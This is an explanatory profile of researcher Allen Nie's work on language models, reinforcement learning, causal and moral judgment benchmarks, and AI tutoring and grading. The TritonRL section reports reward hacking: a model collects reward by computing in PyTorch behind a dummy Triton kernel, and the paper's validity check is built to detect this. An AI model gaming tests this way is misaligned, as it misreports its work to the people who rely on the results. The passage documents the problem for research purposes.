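# Allen Nie: career and research on language models and decision-making

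## Who is Allen Nie, and how did he come to Google DeepMind?

Allen Nie is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he works on reinforcement learning. He joined in 2026 to work with Ching-An Cheng, Alekh Agarwal and others, after a PhD at Stanford University, internships at Microsoft and DeepMind, and a period at Amazon. He studies how machines make decisions and learn from feedback, and has compared their judgments with people's. Nearly all his papers have co-authors, who share credit for the findings.

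A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text; GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are examples. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions, using the rewards that follow them. Nie and Brunskill's research poster *Learning2* (2024) defines it as "learning from data to make high-outcome decisions". For example, a program that tutors a child in arithmetic has to choose the next hint when the child gets stuck. The reward is a number that measures the outcome, such as the child's gain on a later test. The policy is the rule the program uses to pick a hint, given what the child has done so far, and training adjusts that rule to make high rewards more likely. This is hard because the reward may come long after the hint that led to it, and nobody sees what a different hint would have done.

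### Early work on language

Nie's earliest papers are about language. He earned a master's degree in Symbolic Systems at Stanford, a programme that combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. His advisers were Noah Goodman, who works in psychology and computer science, the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky, and James Zou, who applies machine learning to medicine.

With Goodman and Erin Bennett, Nie looked for an inexpensive way to teach a program what sentences mean. Researchers were training such programs either on sentence pairs that people had labelled by hand, at great expense, or on guessing missing words in enormous collections of text. In *DisSent*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) proposed a method between these two approaches, in which the model learns to guess a hidden word that joins two clauses. For example, "She's late to class" and "she missed the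 bus" call for *because*, while "She's good at soccer" and "she missed the goal" call for *but*. The clauses look much alike, so the model needs some grasp of what both of them mean. The team used a grammatical parser to extract 4.7 million such pairs, covering 15 joining words, from unpublished novels.

The trained model picked the right word 67.5% of the time. A simpler model that only counted short word sequences was right 51.8% of the time, so surface cues are fairly useful for this task. *Because* was consistently the hardest word to get right. Still, the trained model's sentence representations matched or beat those of InferSent, a well-known model trained on hand-labelled pairs, on the standard tests Nie and colleagues ran.

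Two years later, the same three researchers moved from predicting the word *because* to generating the explanation that follows it. In *Learning to Explain*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2019) trained a model on about two million sentences from news stories to explain a given event. The model could also answer why-questions after a short procedure rewrote them as statements. Given "An hour later John left because", it produced "He didn't feel safe", which human evaluators ranked above the original ending, in which John had promised Bill to leave. Overall, raters scored its explanations 0.50 for general quality on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.70 for the human originals, though they preferred its grammar. The evaluation measured plausibility, and Nie and colleagues acknowledged that they had sidestepped the question of whether an explanation is correct. In 2023, Nie returned to models and causes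 with MoCa, a comparison of human and machine judgments.

The work with Zou was about veterinary records. Animal hospitals seldom attach standard diagnosis codes to their notes, partly because no large insurance system requires them, so researchers can't easily find every dog with a certain cancer. In *DeepTag*, Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 112,558 notes from Colorado State University that experts had coded by hand. The network labeled each note with codes from a set of 42 and passed the note to a human expert when it was uncertain.

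The system worked much less well on notes from outside the university. The usual score for such systems, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a system assigns wrong codes and when it misses right ones. For tumours, the score was 90.5 on the university's notes and 37.8 on notes from a private clinic in California, where 15.4% of the words had never appeared in training. Across all the codes, the drop was smaller, from 82.4 to 63.4, according to *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records*, a later study by another group that applies newer pretrained models to the same problem. Before that study, Yuhui Zhang, Nie and others published *VetTag* in 2019. They added a first stage of training in which the model learned only to predict the next word in about a million uncoded notes, as large language models do at the start of their training.

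### The PhD and two internships

New doctoral students in computer science at Stanford spend time in several research groups before settling in one. Nie spent the autumn of 2019 with Chris Piech, who works on computer science education, the winter with the linguist Christopher Potts, and the spring of 2020 with Emma Brunskill, whose group studies reinforcement learning and its use in teaching. Brunskill and Piech then co-advised his PhD, which focused on algorithms that support human decisions.

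dblp's *Allen Nie*, a bibliography of his papers up to April 2024, shows the change of subject. All six of his journal and conference papers from 2020 or earlier deal with language. Brunskill co-wrote eight of his nine conference papers from 2021 onwards, including studies of AI that tutors students or grades their programs. Nie wrote the ninth, MoCa, with the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, the language-model researcher Tatsunori Hashimoto and others. As a teaching assistant, he also moved from language-processing courses between 2016 and 2018 to reinforcement learning in 2022 and a seminar on counterfactuals in 2023.

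Nie returned to language models through his internships. In the summer of 2023 he interned at Microsoft Research, where Adith Swaminathan and Ching-An Cheng mentored him on agents, meaning language models that act over many steps. That project produced Trace, an open-source library that uses a language model to revise a program based on how it ran. In 2024 he interned at Google DeepMind under Yi Su, Bo Chang and Minmin Chen. There he fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to get better at exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn which is best. This work led to the paper EVOLvE.

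### Chip code at Amazon

In 2025 Nie worked with a team at Annapurna Labs, the part of Amazon that develops its Trainium AI chips. The team worked on kernels, small programs that specify how a chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. A poor kernel leaves most of the chip idle, and good ones take specialists a long time to write. After NVIDIA released its H100 chip in 2022, about a year passed before kernels for attention, a central operation in language models, reached 37% of the chip's theoretical peak performance, and another year before they approached 85%. Two papers came out of Nie's time there. He is the third of six authors on one and the fifth of nine on the other.

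The first concerns Triton, a fairly new language for writing kernels, with few good examples in models' training data. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes kernels and is rewarded when they run quickly and give the right output. But a model can collect that reward without writing a working kernel, which researchers call reward hacking. It can pass the tests by doing the multiplication in PyTorch, the standard library whose routines the kernel was supposed to replace, and adding a dummy Triton function that only copies data.

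Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TritonRL*, made the reward depend on a validity check. A rule-based program looks for real Triton code and flags calls to PyTorch, and a second, much larger language model judges whether the kernel does the work the task describes. The two rewards are then

- correctness reward = valid × correct
- speed reward = valid × min(speedup, 2)

Here "valid" and "correct" are each 0 or 1. A kernel is correct if it compiles and matches the reference program's output on five random inputs. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's, and it counts as zero if the output is wrong.

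The model writes a plan before it writes code, and Woo and colleagues reward the two separately. With a single reward for the whole answer, an indexing error in the code would count against a good plan. They reward the plan for speed and the code for correctness. Updates to the plan get a tenth of the weight, which gives the model time to learn to implement one kind of plan before the plans change. With separate rewards, the model solved 78 of 100 single-kernel tasks, compared with 75 under the best single reward.

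The validity check matters more. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, first without the check for real functionality and then with it. "Fused" tasks combine several operations in one kernel.

| Model | Single, unchecked | Single, checked | Fused, unchecked | Fused, checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
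| AutoTriton, a rival of the same size | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| TritonRL, GPT-OSS as teacher, more varied inputs | 88 | 88 | 37 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

On single kernels, AutoTriton loses 30 points under the check, while TritonRL loses at most three. On fused tasks, almost all of AutoTriton's 94% comes from shortcuts, but the main version of TritonRL also falls from 77% to 23%, so training against the check did not eliminate shortcuts on harder problems. The version with GPT-OSS as teacher relies on shortcuts much less, yet it solves only five more tasks in a hundred. The same check determined both the training reward and the final scores, so a trick that got past it in training would also count as a success in the results.

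The second paper, *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), relies on search and leaves the language models unchanged. It uses models in three roles. A planner receives a kernel and measurements of how it ran, and proposes one change. An executor writes the new code. A summarizer condenses the clearest successes and failures into short lessons for the planner to use in the next round. The system keeps six kernels at a time, draws twelve plans for each and attempts each plan twice, which yields 144 new kernels per round. The best of these go into the next round. In one run, the planner identified a kernel that was rearranging the same block of data sixteen times inside a loop. The executor moved that step out of the loop, and the stored lesson was to reuse results the program has already computed.

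On 14 kernels from real language-model workloads, AccelOpt raised average performance from 49% to 61% of the theoretical peak on Amazon's Trainium 1 chip and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for kernels did about as well on Trainium 1 but cost 26 times as much. Most of that saving comes from AccelOpt's use of cheaper open models. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude inside AccelOpt, the repeated requests cost only 3.3 times as much as AccelOpt.

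They call AccelOpt self-improving because it stores lessons, but the lessons contributed less than the search. With them, the system reached a similar speed in 13 rounds instead of 16, which cut the cost by 16–17%, but the best kernels were not significantly faster than those from search alone. The search could compete with specialists. Amazon's own tutorial has three human-written versions of one kernel. AccelOpt started from the slowest, which ran at 28.4% of peak, and reached 54.6%, compared with 52.7% for the fastest human-written version. Stanford's graduate course on parallel computing turned an optimization that AccelOpt had found into an extra-credit problem, and about a third of the 131 student teams solved it.

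### The move to DeepMind

Nie had moved from Amazon to Google DeepMind by early 2026. The February 10 version of the TritonRL paper lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, with a note that he did the work at Amazon. He had interned at DeepMind in 2024, and Cheng, his mentor at Microsoft in 2023, had since moved to Google as well. The two are co-authors again on *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which lists Nie at DeepMind in Mountain View and Cheng at Google Research in Kirkland. *POLCA* presents a method for improving programs with a language model when the scores are noisy. One of its four test sets is KernelBench, a collection of kernel-writing tasks that the TritonRL team also used.

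## Do language models judge cause and morality as people do?

When several events together cause an accident, people usually pick out one of them as the cause. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on too, against the rules, and the horse breaks. It took both children's weight to break the horse, but people tend to say that Billy caused the accident because only he broke a rule.

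Psychologists have long used such stories, changing a few words at a time to learn which details affect people's judgments. Nie, Gerstenberg and their four co-authors gave the stories to GPT-4 and older or smaller language models to see whether the same details affect the models' answers. Much newer models have since come out, so the scores are out of date.

### The stories and their factors

The team took 144 causal stories from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four others. Nie, the lead author, transcribed them in 2021 with another graduate student. Each causal story ends with a question about whether someone or something caused the outcome, and each dilemma ends with a question about whether an action is morally permissible. In one dilemma, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in a building, and the question is whether it is permissible to kill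 him first.

The psychologists who wrote the stories varied particular features, which Nie and colleagues call factors. The causal stories have six:

- whether the outcome needed all the events or only one of them
- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the norm in question was a rule or just what usually happens
- whether the person knew they were breaking the norm
- whether they acted or failed to act
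- whether the event came early or late

The dilemmas have five factors, and the bomb story illustrates three of them. The teenager would die anyway, so the harm is inevitable. His death is the means of saving the others, not a side effect. Killing him takes personal force, unlike pressing a button from a distance. The other two factors are whether the person deciding also benefits, and whether the action targets the source of the danger (such as a hijacked plane) or its potential victims. Two annotators labelled the factors in the causal stories, while the labels for the dilemmas came from the original papers.

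To compare models with people, the team recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, for a total of 5,150 answers. A story counts as "yes" if more than 60% of them said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. Of the stories, 46 causal ones and 29 dilemmas are ambiguous, so nearly half the dilemmas have no clear human answer for a model to match.

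### How often the answers matched

Nie and colleagues sorted the models' answers into the same three classes, using a different method for each type of model. Completion models, which continue a piece of text, gave probabilities for "yes" and "no", so the team could apply the 40% and 60% limits directly. Chat models gave only a written answer. When the team asked about a few of the stories ten times each, the answer to each story never changed, so they asked about each story only once and treated the reply as certain. They counted "not sure" as ambiguous.

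Because of this difference, Nie and colleagues warn against comparing completion models with chat models, though they compare one of each later in the paper. The table shows percent agreement with people, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Type | Causal stories | Moral dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 curie | completion | 36.8 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-002 | completion | 37.8 ± 5.6 | 32.3 ± 8.1 |
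| GPT-3.5 davinci-003 | completion | 41.3 ± 5.6 | 20.2 ± 7.3 |
| Claude v1 | chat | 36.1 ± 5.9 | 37.1 ± 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | chat | 35.4 ± 5.6 | 40.3 ± 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 43.1 ± 5.9 | 41.9 ± 8.9 |

GPT-4 scores highest in both columns, but its intervals overlap with those of the other two chat models, almost completely on the dilemmas.

The counts of yes, no and ambiguous stories provide baselines for interpreting these scores. A program that answered "no" to every causal story would score 34.7%, about the same as Claude v1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. A program that answered "ambiguous" to every moral dilemma would score 46.8%, higher than GPT-4. A model that sided with the majority on every clear dilemma but never answered "ambiguous" could score at most 53.2%. The three-way score therefore measures both how well a model agrees with people when they agree with each other and how often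 it is unsure when they are split.

The paper also reports AUC, calculated without the ambiguous stories. AUC is roughly the chance that a model rates "yes" as more probable for a story where people said yes than for one where they said no. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the dilemmas, clearly better than guessing, and 0.61 on the causal stories.

### Which details moved the answers

An overall score can't show why a model agrees or disagrees with people. For that, Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, a statistic from survey research. For each factor it is

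effect = (average rate of "yes" in stories with an attribute) − (average rate of "yes" in stories with the opposite attribute)

The rate is the share of people who answered yes or, for a model, the probability of "yes". Suppose, using made-up rates, that people say "yes, that was the cause" 60% of the time when the event was abnormal and 35% when it was normal. The effect of abnormality is then 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which is about the size of the effect the team measured in people. An effect of zero means that the attribute makes no difference on average, and a negative effect means that it makes "yes" less likely. The team also computed a confidence interval for each effect and treated the result as inconclusive if the interval included zero.

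The models' answers differed from people's on most of the factors that Nie and colleagues discuss:

| Factor | People's usual tendency | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal event | More of a cause than a normal event | davinci-003 leans this way more than people do; the smaller models don't |
| Type of norm | Breaking a rule counts more than doing something unusual | davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo lean the other way; GPT-4, Claude v1 and davinci-002 resemble people |
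| Who benefits | More accepting when the person deciding benefits too | davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 lean the other way; Claude v1 resembles people |
| Personal force | Less accepting when the harm takes personal force | Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 resemble people |
| Means or side effect | More accepting when the harm is a side effect | No model shows a clear tendency |

A model's agreement with people can rise while the reasons for its judgments move away from theirs, as happened with the type of norm. OpenAI made davinci-003 by training davinci-002 further with reinforcement learning on human feedback. Agreement on the causal stories went from 37.8% to 41.3%, a change within the margin of error. Yet davinci-002 gave more weight to broken rules, as people do, and davinci-003 gave more weight to unusual events.

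On some stories, a model can gain points without getting any closer to the way people weigh the details, because the score counts only the final answer. If children hardly ever climb onto an occupied horse, then Billy has done something both forbidden and unusual, and a model that ignored rules would still agree with people that he caused the break. To separate the effect of breaking a rule from the effect of doing something unusual, we'd need a story in which everybody breaks the rule.

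Nie and colleagues saw a similar result when they used a program to search for prompts that would raise agreement. For davinci-002, the best prompt on the dilemmas was "James is a consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results. It raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%, but AUC on the clear dilemmas fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that the prompt pushed many of the probabilities toward the middle, where they count as ambiguous, which raised agreement because nearly half of the dilemmas are ambiguous. People don't judge purely by results. In one story set during the Second World War, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others, and participants overwhelmingly refused.

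Could the models simply have misread the stories? For the weaker ones this is part of the answer. The team took ten causal stories that each of four models had got wrong and asked the model to explain its choice. GPT-3 curie misstated the facts in eight of its ten explanations, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in two each, and GPT-4 in none. So GPT-4 seems to have understood the stories and still answered differently from people. (The sample is small, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.)

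In a separate test, davinci-002 was given passages from the stories and had to name the attribute in each. It was right 85.5% of the time for causal factors and 97.3% of the time for the type of norm. But its overall agreement with people on the causal stories was only 37.8%, so recognizing a relevant detail is a different skill from weighing it as people do. It was right only 57.9% of the time when distinguishing means from side effects, below the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common label. The models of that time may have shown no preference about side effects partly because they couldn't reliably tell which harms were side effects.

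### Weak points of the method

The effects are trustworthy only if the factors vary independently of each other. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars that used the same statistic, ensured this by generating its dilemmas at random. MoCa took its stories from other people's experiments, so its factors may not vary independently. For instance, pushing a man in front of a trolley to stop it involves both personal force and using his death as a means. If many of the dilemmas combine the two, the measured effect of personal force includes some of the effect of using a death as a means. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing on many papers makes the combinations close to random, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates. Their argument is plausible for the causal stories, which come from 20 papers, but much weaker for the dilemmas, which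 come from four.

There are also only 62 dilemmas, and people gave a clear "no" to only ten, so a few stories can change the results. The published intervals may understate this uncertainty. GPT-3 curie's score of 26.6% would be 16.5 dilemmas out of 62, so the score seems to count each dilemma twice, and two answers about the same story are not independent evidence.

For the causal stories, the team preferred pairs in which the original experiment had found a significant change in people's judgments. This makes the stories a good test of whether models respond to the same changes, but it probably also makes the factors look more powerful than they are in everyday stories.

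The participants may not represent people in general, since they all lived in the US or the UK and spoke English as their first language. Each story also had 25 answers, few enough for chance to affect the result. If the wider population were split evenly on a story, a sample of 25 would still give a clear "yes" or "no" about 23% of the time. The match between models and people also depends on the language of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research in which models' moral judgments agreed well with people's in some languages and poorly in others.

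### Tests on newer models

Later studies have used MoCa's ideas more than its stories. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) adopted MoCa's summary of the causal factors and built a larger test. They started from the causal stories in BIG-bench, a shared collection of tests to which Nie's team had submitted an early version of its own dataset. They removed flawed items, added new questions, and had GPT-4o rewrite the stories in new settings with the same logic, for a total of 1,093 stories.

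In one of the stories, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil it and notices that Janet hasn't, but does nothing, and the machine breaks. The question is whether Kate's failure to oil it caused the breakdown, and the accepted answer is yes.

Many people would presumably disagree, and the scores support this. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.8%. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63.7%, GPT-4o 58.7%, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, 57.1%. Always answering yes would score 53.8%. The test has no "ambiguous" class, so a 51–49 split among the original participants is recorded as a yes or no, and even a typical person will often be marked wrong. For the same reason, the scores aren't comparable with MoCa's.

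An early workshop version of MoCa, by Nie, Amdekar and colleagues, had the subtitle *Cognitive Scaffolding for Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues tested a scaffold of this kind. The model lists the events in a story and labels each one by whether the outcome depended on it, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. The model then follows fixed rules, based on the psychological findings, to reach a yes or no answer. This raised GPT-4's score from 63.8% to 71.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57.1% to 69.7%.

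This test is somewhat circular, because Zhang and colleagues had used the same rules to check the answers to the rewritten stories, and every story passed. But GPT-4 gained even more on the causal questions in the original BIG-bench set, from 62.5% to 74.6%, and those answers came from experiments with people. So I think the circularity is a reason to doubt the exact size of the gain, but not that there was a gain. Their analysis also suggests that GPT-4 got many of its right answers by a shortcut. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the outcome would have happened without the event, a factor that the rules use mainly to sort cases. As in MoCa, a better score didn't mean that the model weighed the factors as intended.

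Causal judgment can also mean estimating probabilities. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet, and the two are unrelated. Learning that it rained should not change your estimate of whether the sprinkler was on, but people tend to let it. If you already know the grass is wet, learning that it rained should lower that estimate, but people lower it only a little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most language models avoid the first error and lower the estimate strongly in the second case. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the less human-like models closer to people's estimates, but it made no consistent difference in Zhang and colleagues' stories with yes-or-no questions.

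Newer models often agree with the majority of people on moral questions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that they matched human votes on a set of dilemmas 62% to 88% of the time. The dilemmas and scoring differ from MoCa's, so these figures don't measure progress since 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models come close to people's average preferences in the Moral Machine but exaggerate them, giving almost all-or-nothing answers where people's are graded. The chat models that gave Nie's team the same answer ten times in a row were similarly all-or-nothing.

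More capable models don't necessarily judge morality more like people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of US adults, using a theory that divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Most models gave more weight than the average American to the concerns liberals emphasize and less to those conservatives emphasize, and the difference was greater in larger, more capable models. The author considers the reliance on a single survey sample a limitation.

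### Is closer agreement better?

Nie and colleagues wrote "agreement" instead of "accuracy", the usual term in their field, because they didn't want to imply that a higher score is better. Their main example is who benefits from a harmful action. People are more accepting of the action when the person deciding also saves their own life, while GPT-4 tended to be less accepting. Nie and colleagues suggest that because models are "lifeless systems", we may want them to favour others more than people do.

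They also point to a complication for training. People often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic, a contrast that was stark in research on self-driving cars. A model trained on people's preferences may therefore learn how people want others to behave rather than how they behave themselves. This matters for researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants.

According to the paper's ethics section, which the team credits to Lucy Li, it is unclear whether agreement with people is a desirable goal for the dilemmas. People's moral intuitions include well-documented biases that would be undesirable to copy. A high score also doesn't certify a model as aligned with people, according to the dataset's documentation.

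I think this is right, and that it has to be settled factor by factor. A model that ignores the difference between means and side effects would not trouble a consequentialist, but it would alarm someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means. The agreement score has no bearing on which of them is correct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, object instead that the field concentrates on matching human judgments of curated scenarios, which may be a poor guide to the moral reasoning that models need in actual use. MoCa's stories are curated in this sense. Each comes with the relevant details already selected and the question already posed, and outside an experiment a model would have to do both itself.

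Nie lists "AI/Human Alignment through Statistics and Cognitive Science" among his research interests, but he is not known to have taken a position on AI safety, risk or governance in any talk, interview or post.

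## What happened when AI was used to teach and grade?

Much of Nie's doctoral work with his advisers, Brunskill and Piech, was about education, starting with grading. Code.org, a website where children learn to program, has an assignment called Bounce, in which students build a simple game where a paddle knocks a ball into a goal. A teacher has to play a program like this to grade it, which takes between 20 seconds and 10 minutes. In *Play to Grade* (2021), Nie, Brunskill and Piech estimated that grading every different program for one such assignment would take about 9.5 years of human work.

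### Grading games by playing them

Teachers usually automate grading with unit tests, which give a program a fixed input and check the output. That doesn't work for a game, because the right move depends on what has just happened, and the game Bounce launches the ball in a random direction. Having a model read the code is also difficult, because two programs that look nearly the same can behave very differently, and students submitted 111,773 different programs for Bounce alone. A grader also has to work for the first student who hands in a new assignment, when there are hardly any graded examples to learn from.

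Nie and colleagues had an agent play each student's game. The teacher supplies one correct program and ten broken ones. As the agent plays, two neural networks predict what will happen next. One has learned from the correct game and the other from a broken one. Suppose the ball passes straight through the paddle. The first network expected a bounce, while the second has seen this fault before and predicts it well. The system computes

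difference = (error of the "correct" network) − (error of the "broken" network)

and a large difference counts as evidence of a fault. It makes ten such comparisons and takes a majority vote.

The system correctly graded 93.4% of the programs that more than ten students had submitted and 94.0% of rarer programs. A model that read the code correctly graded 74.2% and 68.4%. The system seldom marked a correct program as broken, but it missed about one broken program in ten. This weakness is bigger than the accuracy suggests because half of the test programs were correct, while about 94% of the rare programs in the full collection are broken. At that rate, more than half of the rare programs it passed would be broken.

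The agent also played to win, so it could miss faults that appear only when the player loses. To address this, Nie and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching suspicious situations, then retrained the fault detector on what the agent found. In a toy driving game, one round of this raised the share of faulty situations the detector caught from 80% to 100%. They didn't need this method for Bounce, where most faults show up near the goal.

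*Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (2022), a follow-up that Nie co-wrote, dealt with Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks. The team had no real student programs for it, so they wrote 64 with common mistakes and held back half for testing. In one, the ball gets stuck on the paddle, but only if the paddle hits it from the side. *A Fast and Accurate Machine Learning Autograder for the Breakout Assignment* (2024) presented an autograder for real Breakout homework. The autograder's agent played each game and gave human graders videos of the faults it found. Grading this way took 44% less time than grading by hand and was slightly more accurate.

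### A maths tutor that learned from its pupils

Unlike a grader, a tutor also has to choose what to do next. In *Reinforcement learning tutor better supported lower performers in a math task* (2024; preprint 2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues describe a tutor they built for children in grades 3 to 5. The children measure a box of chocolates and calculate its volume and weight to work out whether a boat can safely carry it. A friendly monster character answers their messages.

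The monster had four kinds of reply: a direct hint, a guiding question ("Have you heard of a unit cube?"), encouragement, or a smiley face. Educators and designers had written the replies in advance, so the policy chose only which kind to send. It based the choice on the child's grade, first test score, maths anxiety, current step and failed attempts, along with three measures of the tone and content of the child's last message. The reward for each child was

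reward = (test questions newly answered correctly) − 0.013 × (hints given) + 0.1 × (replies the child marked helpful) − 8 if the child quit

In a randomized controlled trial, 269 children got the tutor and 70 did the same maths without the story or the monster. The policy changed 28 times during the trial and never settled. Ruan and colleagues think this was partly because each update used data from only ten children, and when a batch already knew the material, there was nothing to improve.

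On an eight-question test, the tutored children gained 0.84 points on average and the others 0.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children who started with two points or fewer gained more, and the 41 of them who had the tutor improved by 2.02 points. In a second trial, with a fixed policy and only 35 children in the analysis, seven low starters with the tutor improved by 2.29 points. The tutored low starters' advantage over untutored ones was not statistically significant in either trial after correction for the number of comparisons.

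Part of a two-point gain would probably have happened anyway, since children who do very badly on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next. The untutored children's scores give an estimate of how much, but very few of those children started with low scores (14 in the first trial and five in the second, going by the engagement survey). The trials also can't distinguish the effect of the learned policy from that of the rest of the software, because they had no group whose monster chose its replies at random.

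### Choosing a policy from old records

Before the second trial, Ruan and colleagues had to settle on one policy, and they had 108 combinations of training method and settings to choose from. Nobody can try 108 policies on schoolchildren. The alternative is to estimate from existing records how well each policy would have done, by giving more weight to children whom the old tutor happened to treat as the new policy would:

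estimated value = Σ(weight × reward) / Σ(weight)

A child's weight is the probability that the new policy would have sent the replies the child got, divided by the probability that the old policy would have. If the new policy was twice as likely to send them, the child counts twice.

To estimate fairly how well a policy works, researchers need records it has not trained on, so they usually train on one part of the records and test on the other. With few records, the result depends heavily on how they are split. If the handful of children who did very well all end up in the test part, no method can learn what helped them, and if they all end up in the training part, researchers can't use the test to identify a good policy. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases a single split has a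 substantial chance of picking the wrong method, while averaging over many splits almost certainly picks the right one.

Their pipeline makes several random half-and-half splits of the records. For each split, it trains every candidate method on one half and estimates the result on the other. It then retrains the method with the best average on all the records.

In a simulation of 1,000 patients with sepsis, five splits led to policies that scored 6.75 on average, close to the best possible 7.86. Five-fold cross-validation, a standard method that tests on a different fifth of the records each time, scored −1.92. The benefit was much smaller in a tutoring simulator based on about 200 children, where five splits scored 1.38, cross-validation scored 1.19, and the best possible score was 1.43. The benefit also shrinks as the number of records grows. Because the pipeline uses every record for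 training, it can't reliably estimate how well its final policy will do, which a school would want to know before adopting a tutor.

Ruan and colleagues used a similar procedure with ten splits. The policy that did best was a tiny network that imitated the tutor's average behaviour over the first trial, and they used it with the children in the second trial.

### GPT-4 in a coding course

Unlike the maths tutor, which could only send replies that people had written, GPT-4 writes its own. In 2023, Nie and eight co-authors tested it in Code in Place, a free online programming course with human teachers. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which included the 5,831 students still active after the first week. The team offered 3,581 of them a chat page with GPT-4 and told them about it by email. Students saw a short handout on its benefits and risks before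 using it, and the model had instructions not to give away homework answers. Nine days later, all students could take an optional four-hour exam.

| Group | Students | Took the exam | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No offer | 2,250 | 48.4% | 86.1 |
| Offered GPT-4 | 3,581 | 44.1% | 87.0 |
| Offered and used it | 510 | 62.4% | 88.4 |
| Offered and didn't use it | 3,071 | 41.1% | 86.6 |

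Only 14.2% of the students with the offer used it before the exam. They took the exam far more often than the rest, but they had also attended more classes before the offer, so they were probably keener to begin with. Students received the offer at random but chose whether to use it, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows.

That comparison gives the effect of the offer, which Nie and colleagues call the advertisement effect. Exam participation was 4.3 percentage points lower in the group with the offer (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9), and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the team's 15 tests. Homework completion fell by a similar amount. Most of the drop in exam participation must have come from students who never opened the chat. If it had come only from students who used the chat, about 93% of them would have to have taken the exam had there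 been no offer, but fewer than half of all students took it.

The effect on the users themselves takes more work to estimate, because nobody knows which students in the other group would have used GPT-4 if they had been able to. The standard solution is

effect on users = (effect of the offer) / (share of students who use it)

Nie and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 raised its users' exam scores by 6.86 points. The 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 14.13, and the gain was not significant after correction. They used a more elaborate version of the following calculation. Suppose an offer raises the average score by one point and a fifth of students take it up. If the offer does nothing for the others, the users must have gained five points on average.

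This calculation assumes that the offer affects scores only through use of the tool. Nie and colleagues consider that reasonable, and among students who took the exam, those who ignored the offer scored about the same as those who never got one. But the offer also changed whether people took the exam, apparently even people who never tried GPT-4, so the assumption is weaker than it looks.

The exam was also optional, and more than half of the scores are missing. If the offer had not lowered participation, about 150 more students in the offered group would have taken the exam. If those students had averaged about 77, instead of the typical 86, the two groups would have had the same average. The offered group's higher average would then be due only to weaker students skipping the exam.

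To deal with this, the team trained a model to fill in the missing scores from what they knew about each student, such as age, coding experience and early attendance. This works only if those facts account for everything that affects both a student's score and the decision to take the exam, and they can't account for, say, how busy someone was that week. Without the filled-in scores, the estimated gain was 4.49 points and its interval included zero. Even with them, the offer raised the average by only 0.67 points. Dividing that by 14.2% gives 4.7, so the published 6.86 also depends on details of the statistical model. The drop in participation is much better established than the gain in scores.

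In countries that rank low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and living standards, exam participation was 27.5% without the offer of GPT-4 and 42.3% with it. This 14.8-point rise is based on only 180 students and was not significant after correction. Only 16 students in this group used GPT-4, so the tool itself could explain the whole rise only if nearly all of them would otherwise have skipped the exam.

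### Why did fewer students take the exam?

New features usually make students more active, and they did in earlier experiments in the same course that used the same kind of advertising. Nie and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop, but the trial could not test any of them directly.

The offer may have reminded students that AI could take the jobs they were training for. Nearly half had said they wanted to work as programmers. Participation fell by about six points among students aged 23 to 40, but by only about one point among those aged 18 to 22. Among students with the offer, those who wanted a programming job were slightly less likely to take the exam, but this is weak evidence because the same may have been true without the offer.

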